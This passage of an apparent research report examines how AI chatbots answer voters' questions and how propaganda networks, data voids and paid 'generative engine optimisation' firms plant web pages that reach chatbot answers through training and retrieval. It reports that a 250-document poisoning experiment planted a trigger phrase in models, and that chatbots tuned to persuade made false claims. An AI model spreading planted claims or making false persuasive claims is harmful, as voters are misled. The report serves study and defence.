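| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | about 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Overall, 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were right on the main point but left out a detail a voter could need, such as a deadline. About 12 per cent were out of date or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day, and a fifth of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information about past elections.

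With 150 ordinary questions per model in each language, the gap between 89 and 61 per cent is too wide to be luck. But the four weaker models scored within a few points of each other in English, and a second run might rank them differently. The team also chose states with recent changes in election law, so the questions were harder than average. They tested five of the models through the developer interface, which may lack safeguards that the companies' consumer apps have. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have all released newer models since June.

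Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found much worse results in May 2026. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, it put more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did 52 per cent of Grok's. Nine in ten election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

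Part of the difference comes from Forum AI's scoring, which marked an answer down for any error. Long answers therefore had more chances to fail, and questions about political disputes leave more room for error than questions about registration deadlines. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, formerly head of news partnerships at Meta, argues that outside companies such as hers should test chatbots. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The Star does not give the versions tested, so readers can't tell how many the companies have since replaced.

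Two of Forum AI's results matter more for influence operations than its headline figures. The answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. Of the answers on foreign policy, 35 per cent cited state-controlled media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT; for ChatGPT, the figure was 51 per cent. A Filipino who asks a chatbot about the South China Sea may therefore get an answer based partly on Chinese state newspapers, even without a covert operation.

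Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on events that were only hours old. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they drew 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reports on six regional BBC services. They put the questions to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini, and collected 12,600 answers. The best systems answered around 95 per cent of the questions correctly.

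Voters, however, do not give chatbots four options to choose from. When the researchers asked for free answers instead, the best systems scored 11 to 13 points lower, which would make them wrong about one time in six. All six models now have successors, which probably do better.

Most of the errors came from poor search results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account by two of the researchers, sorts the 1,497 wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions by type. In 39 per cent of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 33 per cent, it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. A better model will not fix this on its own if it still reads the wrong page. Whoever publishes the page a chatbot finds also has a large influence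 on the answer, and planted material exploits this.

### Spanish, Hindi, Indonesian and the missing Tagalog test

Every model in the audit of American election rules did worse in Spanish than in English. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish. Most of the decline came from incomplete answers, which often gave the correct rule but omitted the exception. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12 to 18 per cent.

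In the BBC test, every chatbot did worst in Hindi. They averaged 79 per cent on Hindi questions, against 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. Stanford HAI attributes this to the search step, since the models read Hindi well. When asked a question in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a chatbot answered 10 per cent, based on an English trade website that gave 10 to 12 per cent. The BBC's Hindi report said 7 per cent. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made the preference for English pages look stronger than it would be for a user in Delhi.

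Indonesian is the only Southeast Asian language covered by the audits discussed here. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight free chatbots on sensitive subjects in fifteen countries during 2025, in English and in local languages. Experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The two Indonesian subjects were former president Joko Widodo's alleged attempts to hold on to power and the conflict in West Papua. Indonesia ranked near the bottom, averaging about 3.9 or just below, while the United Kingdom and four other countries scored above 4.1.

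That difference is hard to interpret. The two British subjects were immigration and the National Health Service, and the chatbots had little trouble with questions about the health service. Some experts may also have marked more strictly than others, and the averages combine answers in both languages, so they can't show whether the chatbots did worse in Indonesian. The experts' comments are more informative. Answers about West Papua tended to mention "long-standing tensions" without conveying how many allegations against the security forces local reporters had collected. Such answers would suit a military unit that wants the subject kept vague, even if the unit had planted nothing.

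None of these three teams tested Tagalog, Cebuano or Thai. The Hindi result suggests that chatbots would do worse in these languages than in English, but the problem may be less severe in the Philippines than in India. Much of the Philippine national press publishes in English, so a chatbot that answers a Tagalog question from English pages would often draw on Rappler or the Inquirer rather than a foreign trade website. The risk is probably greater for provincial politics, where much of the discussion takes place in Cebuano or Ilocano on Facebook and there is little written record in any language.

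Chatbots from different companies also use different sources. In the American audit, only Meta's Muse Spark regularly cited social media, chiefly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Its answers were no worse when it did, at least on American election rules. But 79 per cent of Filipinos use Facebook for news, and a chatbot that draws on Facebook posts could pick up material that ChatGPT would never retrieve from the news-like pages that advertising agencies run.

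The audits rank the chatbots differently. Grok had the highest average in the fifteen-country study, the most election errors in Forum AI's audit and a middling score on American voting rules. Each test used different questions and probably different versions of the chatbots, so a ranking from any one test is little help to a voter choosing a chatbot.

### When the question already contains a mistake

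Paid operators often reach voters before chatbots do. Someone who has seen a false story on TikTok may ask a chatbot about it as if it were true, and how well the chatbot responds depends a good deal on how well known the falsehood is.

De la Fuente and colleagues included 600 leading questions, 300 each in English and Spanish, based on claims that have circulated for years, such as tampering with voting machines or mass voting by noncitizens. The models mostly rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4 per cent of the time in English. Gemini's replies were ambiguous 18 per cent of the time and Muse Spark's 22 per cent. The models resisted the claims about equally well in Spanish. An AI model coded the replies, and analysts who checked a 5 per cent sample judged it at least 92 per cent accurate.

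Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of their questions about the United States and Canada, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the original questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on the altered ones. The weakest model accepted invented facts 64 per cent of the time.

Noticing a false detail did not guarantee a correct answer, either. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false details but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged fewer, 59 per cent, but did best overall, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. The test had only about a hundred questions, but a fall from around 90 per cent to 19 is far larger than chance would explain.

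The two results are compatible because journalists and officials have written extensively about why American voting machines were not rigged, so a chatbot that searches for the claim finds the rebuttal, but nobody had rebutted a detail that a researcher had changed that morning. The rumour before the 2026 Bangsamoro election that the Supreme Court had ordered a postponement falls between these cases. On the first day, a chatbot might well have given reasons to a voter who asked why the court had postponed the vote. Once the chairman of the election commission had denied the story and newspapers had quoted him, a chatbot could find the denial. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer new, slightly wrong claims to famous lies.

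### Which party, and which names

ChatGPT told Johnson that it should not say how to vote, but it has been less cautious elsewhere. XYZ describes a test in which researchers at the Open University of Catalonia sent more than 1,200 queries about Spanish politics to the main chatbots. They took voters' worries from a state polling agency and asked questions such as whom to vote for if unemployment was the main concern. ChatGPT and Grok were more willing to point to a party than Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which tried harder to stay neutral.

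The governing Socialists received the most recommendations on every platform and in every language tested. The conservative People's Party came up most often in the answers, but the chatbots explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. The researchers attributed the Socialists' lead to their websites, which had question-and-answer sections and tables that chatbots could read easily. The test does not rule out other causes, such as the political leaning of the models or the way the questions were framed. For example, a voter who names unemployment as her main worry raises a subject on which parties of the left have a great deal to say.

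The wording of the question probably also explains some of the gap between Spain and West Virginia. A voter who just asks for a name is asking for an endorsement, which chatbots are trained not to give. A request that mentions a concern, such as jobs, looks more like a matching exercise, and the chatbot can answer it by reporting which party promises the most on that issue. Samonte's voters made a similar request when they asked for help filling twelve places.

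Party matters much less in a Philippine Senate race, where a chatbot's answer has to be a list of people. Even a chatbot that is polite about every candidate leaves most of the 66 off a list of twelve. Some of the voters Samonte describes reconsidered their choices, without anyone arguing with them, after a chatbot listed activists whom the mainstream media had hardly covered.

### Told to persuade, or asked a question

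Chatbots can be very persuasive when told to argue a case. Two teams published large experiments on this in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. According to XYZ's summary of the *Nature* study, a team led by Hause Lin had Americans, Canadians and Poles talk to chatbots that campaigned for candidates before national elections. The chatbots were around four times as persuasive as traditional campaign videos and worked better in Canada and Poland than in the United States.

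XYZ reports how a chatbot's effect compares with a video's, not how many votes either would change. If a video persuades one viewer in a thousand, a chatbot four times as effective persuades four in a thousand. The American field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found that ordinary campaigning had no effect on average. XYZ's experiment also recorded the stated preferences of people who had agreed to take part, which may differ from the votes people cast weeks later, after hearing from the other side.

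Filipinos, with their weak party loyalties, might also be easier to move than Americans, but neither team tested them.

The *Science* study found that chatbots persuaded people mostly by overwhelming them with facts and arguments. But tuning the models to be more persuasive also made them less truthful. One likely reason is that any candidate has a limited number of good arguments that are true, and a model pushed to keep making claims will run out of them and make false ones. Lin's team also found false claims, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, thinks the models reproduce a pattern in what people share, since earlier American research found that right-wing voters shared more misleading content.

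Both experiments depended on telling the model to win votes for a candidate, which ordinary voters do not do. A model given that instruction selects facts that favour the candidate, replies to each objection and keeps returning to its case. When a voter asks neutrally what the candidate has done, the same model will normally mention the criticism as well, and the conversation ends when she has her answer. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth.

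A campaign could build its own chatbot and instruct it to persuade, and voters might use it if they did not know who was behind it. But a firm that publishes pages for ChatGPT to find supplies only some of the material for an answer, while OpenAI controls the instructions. The fourfold advantage over campaign videos is therefore a poor guide to what planted pages could achieve.

Some of a chatbot's influence can come from the voter's own views. Johnson called ChatGPT "just kind of a people pleaser" that leaned whichever way he did. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out whatever supports the user's existing view, so people leave more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". This would harden opinions but change few of them, and it would help a candidate only with voters who already liked him.

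In the British survey, nearly one in five said they had changed their opinion of an issue or a politician after using a chatbot, and more than three-quarters thought AI-generated information was neutral. People are not good judges of what changed their minds, and learning a correct fact is a good reason to change them. The belief that AI-generated information is neutral is more worrying, because people who hold it have little reason to look for the interest behind an answer.

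A rough calculation suggests how many votes are at stake when voters ask chatbots for a list of names. Suppose that one Filipino voter in a hundred asks for a list of senators, which is about the British rate on the lower reading. Suppose also that planted material adds a candidate to one list in ten, and that everyone copies the list exactly. He would gain 1,000 votes for every million people voting, or 0.1 per cent. On the higher British reading he would gain 4,500. Both figures are too high if voters check the list and change it, as Samonte's voters often did.

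In a town of 40,000 voters, the lower rate would give a mayoral candidate 40 extra votes. But planted material would probably get onto far more than one list in ten there, since a chatbot might find almost nothing else about the race. If the material got onto every list, the candidate would gain 400 votes.

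## How planted material gets into AI answers

A page written to influence chatbots can reach an answer if a developer trains a model on it, or if a chatbot finds it while searching the web to answer a voter's question.

### Training

Many AI models are trained partly on Common Crawl, a public archive that saves roughly two billion web pages a month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that in November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. A year later it held about 40,000. That equals only one page in 50,000 of a single month's collection, but a few hundred pages could be most of a model's training data on an obscure subject.

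A page in the Common Crawl archive does not necessarily end up in a model's training text, because developers filter the text and remove duplicates first. DFRLab tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training text ends in December 2023, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could write the rest. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model failed the same test for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

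Whether planted material reaches a model also depends partly on luck. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites carry state media under other names. Common Crawl saved many of their pages without the content because of how the firms built the sites. But it saved the paid press releases on the same sites in full, and Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost verbatim.

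These tests show what a model has memorised, not what a chatbot will tell a voter. DFRLab used the version of Llama that Meta had not yet trained to hold conversations. A chatbot might be able to recite the RT article and still reply that the story is false, because its training text also included the rebuttals.

It is unclear how many pages it would take to change a model's answer about a politician. DFRLab cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Changing a model's answer to a factual question that thousands of other pages cover is probably much harder.

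A company cannot simply delete propaganda from a finished model, and DFRLab argues that the only remedy is a full and very expensive retraining. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because companies replace their models often and can clean the text before they train the next one. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde excluded sites on blacklists of propaganda outlets but still found plenty of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in Russian. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents by subject and dropped those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics, about 5 per cent of the total. This must have removed a good deal of accurate writing too. A similar blacklist for the Philippines would be hard to draw up, since it is often unclear who owns the news-like pages that advertising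 agencies run.

### Retrieval

Planted material gets into answers much faster through retrieval. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published test pages on invented subjects. Google indexed the pages on better-placed sites within two days. By the 25th day, when the researchers took their measurements, chatbots were citing many of them.

| | Training | Retrieval |
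|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months or years, until a developer collects the page and releases a model trained on it | Days or weeks |
| Cost | Usually many pages, with no way to tell whether a developer kept them | One page can be enough |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model, and longer if the next one learns from the same text | Until the page goes offline, a company blocks it or better pages outrank it |
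| Visibility | No link, so the claim is very hard to trace | Usually a link to the page |

The 2025 Philippine Senate campaign lasted about three months. An article published on its first day could not have affected a model whose training text ended the year before, but a chatbot could have found it through a web search the same week. Most campaign questions are about recent events, and chatbots usually search to answer those.

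Training could matter for the presidential election in May 2028, because developers could use a page published now to train models that voters use by then. Nobody, including whoever commissioned the page, would ever know for certain whether it had worked.

Planted material is easier to trace when a chatbot retrieves it from the web. Of the 156 answers in which Guerra and colleagues found their test material, 144 linked to the page it came from. Journalists can collect links like these and look into who owns the sites.

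### Data voids

Planted pages do best in a data void, where a search finds little else. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who founded the research institute Data & Society, named the problem in *Data Voids* (2018).

One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated listings from weather, directory and land-price sites. Someone with an agenda could easily have added a new page to those results. The first page matters because fewer than 3 per cent of Bing searches lead to the second page.

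Voids can also open suddenly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a Baptist church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search results cut the headline short, so readers saw only the accusation.

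A mayoral race in a small Philippine town resembles Harrold-Oklaunion. The void may last for years, because the national press has no reason to cover the town and the candidates post on Facebook, which many chatbots don't read. Thousands of articles about Sara Duterte exist from her time as mayor, vice president and presidential candidate, so planted material would have trouble changing an answer about her record. A new and very specific claim about her could still create a void.

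A fresh rumour creates a void like the one after the Sutherland Springs shooting, which closes once officials and reporters respond. This is likely to take longer in a regional language. Fact-checkers who publish in English and Tagalog may not notice a story spreading in Cebuano, and may never publish a correction in Cebuano. An English correction would still help, since chatbots often search in English when the question is in another language. But a rumour about one town's flood relief may never get a correction in any language.

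A gap in the information a chatbot can find does no harm until someone fills it. If a rumour appears only in Facebook posts that the chatbot cannot read, it may tell the voter that it found no information.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a network of at least 193 pro-Russian websites. According to VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the oldest dated from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the network added sites for occupied areas. In June 2023 it launched five sites for Western audiences under the name Pravda, Russian for "truth".

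Software copied all of the sites' content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and the five Western portals published 152,464 articles in under three months. The translation was careless, and one French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five portals averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which is very few for so many articles. VIGINUM also found that the French site did not rank near the top of Google for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" but could rank first for narrow queries about current events.

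The network is best known for publishing 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure that appears in NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit, estimated that figure from a sample of the network's output, but its own announcement says only "at least 3 million" a year. By the end of 2025, DFRLab (2025) put the network's total at more than 3.7 million articles, which is hard to reconcile with 3.6 million in 2024 alone unless DFRLab's data covers only part of the network.

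The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it thought the network was doing. It reasoned that a publisher with so much text and so few readers was probably writing for machines. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, agreed and quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

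Dougan was describing his own methods, so this is weak evidence about the people who run Pravda. VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites began before chatbots were widely used, and copying takes so few resources that the operators could keep them running without a clear purpose.

The evidence of intent is better for another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the agency. The documents include plans for sites that would influence both search engines and chatbots, among them a Wikipedia lookalike for Armenia with slanted entries on local politicians and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The agency built at least three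 of the lookalike sites before the hosting company blocked them. The plans are weaker evidence of what the agency achieved than of what it wanted to sell.

### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It raised each claim three times, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.2 per cent refuted it and 18.2 per cent gave no real answer.

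*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published that October in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a much less alarming result. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

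The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots gave a reason. Zelensky had not banned it, and Truth Social's owner had never offered the app in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site. NewsGuard also included requests that voters rarely make, meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and did not report those results separately. It counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

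Some of the questions Alyukov and colleagues chose lowered their average. Three of the 13 were about famous falsehoods that journalists have debunked for years, and the 96 answers to them contained no Pravda links. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 links, and five narrow questions the team wrote produced 20.

The two audits agree more closely on how often chatbots link to Pravda stories than on how often they repeat the claims in them. NewsGuard found links in 56 of its 450 answers, or 12 per cent, and the other team found them in 8 per cent.

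The 8 per cent average also covers large differences between chatbots and between questions. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the study. The team asked Copilot each question eight times, and on three questions it linked to a Pravda site every time. One of these was whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. The same question about Ukraine, a much better-known claim, drew no Pravda links from any chatbot.

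Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids rather than grooming explain the links. Their evidence for the voids is strong, but the two explanations overlap, because a network that republishes thousands of obscure claims will fill many voids whether or not anyone planned it. Their test also could not show much about training. Common Crawl held only 37 of the English site's articles five months earlier, so the models they tested had probably learned almost nothing from it. Models trained on text from 2025 might behave differently.

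They are right to warn against exaggeration. They point out that Kremlin campaigns often inflate their influence to justify their budgets, and a headline about infected chatbots helps a contractor who needs to show results.

Later audits have produced figures both higher and lower than NewsGuard's. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that in May 2025 chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24 per cent of the time, counting answers that gave no information as failures. Counted the same way, the March figure was 52 per cent. The chatbots may have improved, or the May claims may have been easier to counter.

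InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a July 2026 report by the British think tank Demos on 3,000 answers from five models. Demos asked about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites about 70 per cent of the time. GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones.

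| Audit | Questions | Answers | Repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally, as a fact and as a hostile request | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some about famous falsehoods and some very narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned Russian outfit | 3,000 | About 17%, and another 31% used them without naming the origin |
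| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen because coverage was scarce | 256 | About 70% |

Averaging these percentages would not give a general rate at which chatbots repeat propaganda. Most voters ask about well-covered subjects, where the rate is probably closer to 5 per cent and may be even lower. GDI's test is closer to the situation of someone who asks about an obscure claim soon after hearing it.

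### An experiment with invented subjects

The audits of Russian propaganda could not control what else was on the web. Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi solved this by making up harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and checking that hardly any information about them existed. They published one page on each of 56 claims and took the pages down after the study.

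The team tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The team asked each system about every claim in neutral, enthusiastic and sceptical tones. The planted material appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31 per cent.

Whether a planted page reached chatbots' answers depended most on the site that carried it. Pages on a long-established site reached 56 per cent of answers, and pages on newer sites that Google had indexed reached 29 per cent. Pages on new sites that search engines had been left to discover for themselves reached none of 135 answers. False details about a recent event appeared in answers most often, and conspiracy theories least often. The researchers suspect that loaded questions make chatbots more cautious, but they did not test this. Page features that marketers recommend for attracting AI systems made no detectable difference, but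 only ten of the 56 pages lacked these features, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

Voters could do little to protect themselves by changing their tone or choosing a different chatbot. The success rate was 28 per cent for sceptical questions and 34 per cent for enthusiastic ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The choice of chatbot made no reliable difference overall either. A sceptical tone did make warnings more common. Of the answers that cited or used the planted material, 41 per cent carried a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16 per cent when it was neutral and 27 per cent across all tones. In total, 109 of the 504 answers (22 per cent) passed on the invented claim without a warning.

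The experiment assumes that the user has already heard the unusual claim and asks about it by name. In a campaign, the influencers and account operators who already post to social media would spread the claim. The pages also had less competition than they would in a real election. Even an obscure mayor has election results and perhaps an old news story, so 31 per cent may be too high for a real town. But the team published only one page per claim, and an agency could publish on several sites at once. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

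The study cost 1,080 dollars, presumably not counting the researchers' time. That is about 60,000 pesos, the price of three months' work from the anonymous content team that one campaign hired in 2022.

### Evidence from Southeast Asia

Two of the invented claims concerned Singapore. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red for safety reasons, and the other was about a fictional start-up in the country's 2026 budget. Each appeared in eight of nine answers. Both were attached to recent events, the type of claim that worked best. They show that chatbots can repeat new false claims even about a well-documented country. All the questions were in English, so the results don't cover Malay, Tagalog or Thai.

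NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested the ten leading chatbots in seven languages, none of them Southeast Asian. The chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer 55 per cent of the time in Russian, 51 per cent in Chinese, 43 per cent in English and 34 per cent in French. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) also found significantly more errors about European elections in languages other than English. But in NewsGuard's test the chatbots did better in French than in English, so the amount of text in a language cannot fully explain the differences. NewsGuard blames the Russian and Chinese results on state-controlled and low-quality sources.

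On that reasoning, Tagalog may be safer than Russian, because the Philippines has independent newspapers and fact-checkers. Cebuano and Ilocano have fewer of both. The Indonesian questions in the fifteen-country audit of free chatbots tested balance and accuracy on sensitive subjects, so they do not show how easily a planted page would get into an answer.

### What keeps planted pages out

Source ranking is the biggest obstacle, as the complete failure of the pages on unknown sites shows. It works less well against an agency that already runs a news site with years of articles, because search engines may rank that site much like any other local outlet.

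A company can also block a site from its chatbot's searches, which is far easier than removing its content from a trained model, but companies have done this unevenly. The EU banned RT and Sputnik soon after the invasion of Ukraine, yet The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still giving users their content. Companies that miss two of the best-known propaganda outlets are unlikely to have a list of pages run for politicians in Cebu. Blocking one site may not be enough either, because the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and its claims remain available from the sources it copies, according to NewsGuard.

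A chatbot that repeated a claim only when independent sources agreed would reject many single planted pages, and would have rejected every page in the Abu Dhabi experiment. But it is hard to tell whether sources are independent. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, about four-fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. A claim that appears on a Pravda site and in a Wikipedia article citing it has one source, but a chatbot may count two. The same can happen in Cebu City, where short-staffed newsrooms copied from information pages that politicians controlled. A strict corroboration rule would also exclude true stories that only one provincial newspaper had reported.

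Refusing to answer is the safest response to a rumour nobody has checked. But NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, just as it does repeating the claim, so developers who care about their score have little reason to prefer it. Refusals can also hurt voters. Someone who asks about a provincial board candidate and gets no answer may go back to Facebook, where the candidate's operators are active in the comments. Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that removing bad pages is not enough, because new ones will fill the same gap unless someone publishes something better. For a local race, this could be an election office page listing each candidate's record.

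## Firms that sell influence over AI answers

Marketing firms that sell higher Google rankings now also sell more favourable answers from chatbots. They call the service generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation, and they pitch it mostly to companies that want ChatGPT to recommend their products. Some also work for governments and election candidates.

Suppose a mayor in Cebu province learns that ChatGPT still mentions a graft complaint against him that a court dismissed years ago. A GEO firm would begin with an audit, repeatedly asking several chatbots the questions a voter might ask and recording the replies and the pages they cite. The audit might show that most replies rely on one newspaper story about the complaint. The firm would then advise the mayor on which sources to work on. It might write a page for his website that explains the court's decision, and ask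 the newspaper for a follow-up story. A month later it would repeat the questions and show him how many replies now mention the dismissal.

Reporting results to the client is the last step and the easiest to fake. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one hour to the next, so a firm could ask twenty times and send the client a screenshot of the one favorable answer. An honest report would include every result from before and after the work. It would also include results for some questions the firm had not worked on, to help show whether any change came from the firm's work or from an update by the chatbot's developer.

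Piro, a New York media company, sells a package called "AI Story Optimization". According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the firm offers to map the Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts, product reviews and other material that AI models use, and to score each source by its effect on answers. This is a sales claim, and a client would struggle to check the scores.

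### Clock Tower X and the Israeli government

The best-documented political contract for GEO is Israel's deal with Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political publicity for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label their material. Journalists can therefore read the terms, which they can almost never do with such contracts in the Philippines.

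Israel's government advertising agency worked through Havas, an international media company, which hired Parscale's firm in September 2025. Havas had earlier hired SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democrats. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that SKDK had planned to flood social media with automated pro-Israel posts. SKDK denied carrying out that work and ended the contract.

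Clock Tower X agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine. That meant publishing pages meant to change how ChatGPT and similar systems describe Israel. The firm also had to make at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, plus 5,000 variants of them, and buy 50 million views a month, mostly among people in their teens and twenties. It agreed to place Israel's messages on the radio shows and websites of Salem Media, a conservative Christian company where Parscale is also an executive.

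Clock Tower X's first contract was worth 6 million dollars over four months. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) report in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* that by May 2026 the firm had received more than 15 million and passed 13 million of it on to other firms, including an AI company that ran a mass texting campaign. In June Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of 4.5 million dollars, from April to October. These total 31.5 million, which, added to the earlier 15 million, gives the 46.5 million that news outlets have reported.

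The 46.5 million dollars covered more than the effort to change chatbots' answers. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) describes the whole sum as a contract for the chatbot project, but much of the earlier money went on advertising and text messages, and the June schedule lists all seven payments as "Digital Advertising". The filings don't show what the websites cost, but a few hundred articles would normally cost a tiny fraction of that sum.

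Reporters have counted between nine and eleven sites. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* lists eleven, each with its own subject. Econora covers trade between the United States and Israel, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal looks like a fact-checking service. Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), an article about a planned American nuclear plant in Israel, follows the sites' shared format, with a table of contents, five "key takeaways", short sections under plain headings and a conclusion. The page ends with a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel.

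Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, helped design the sites. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it picked up their pages. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that publishers can only make their facts "eligible to be part of" the answer.

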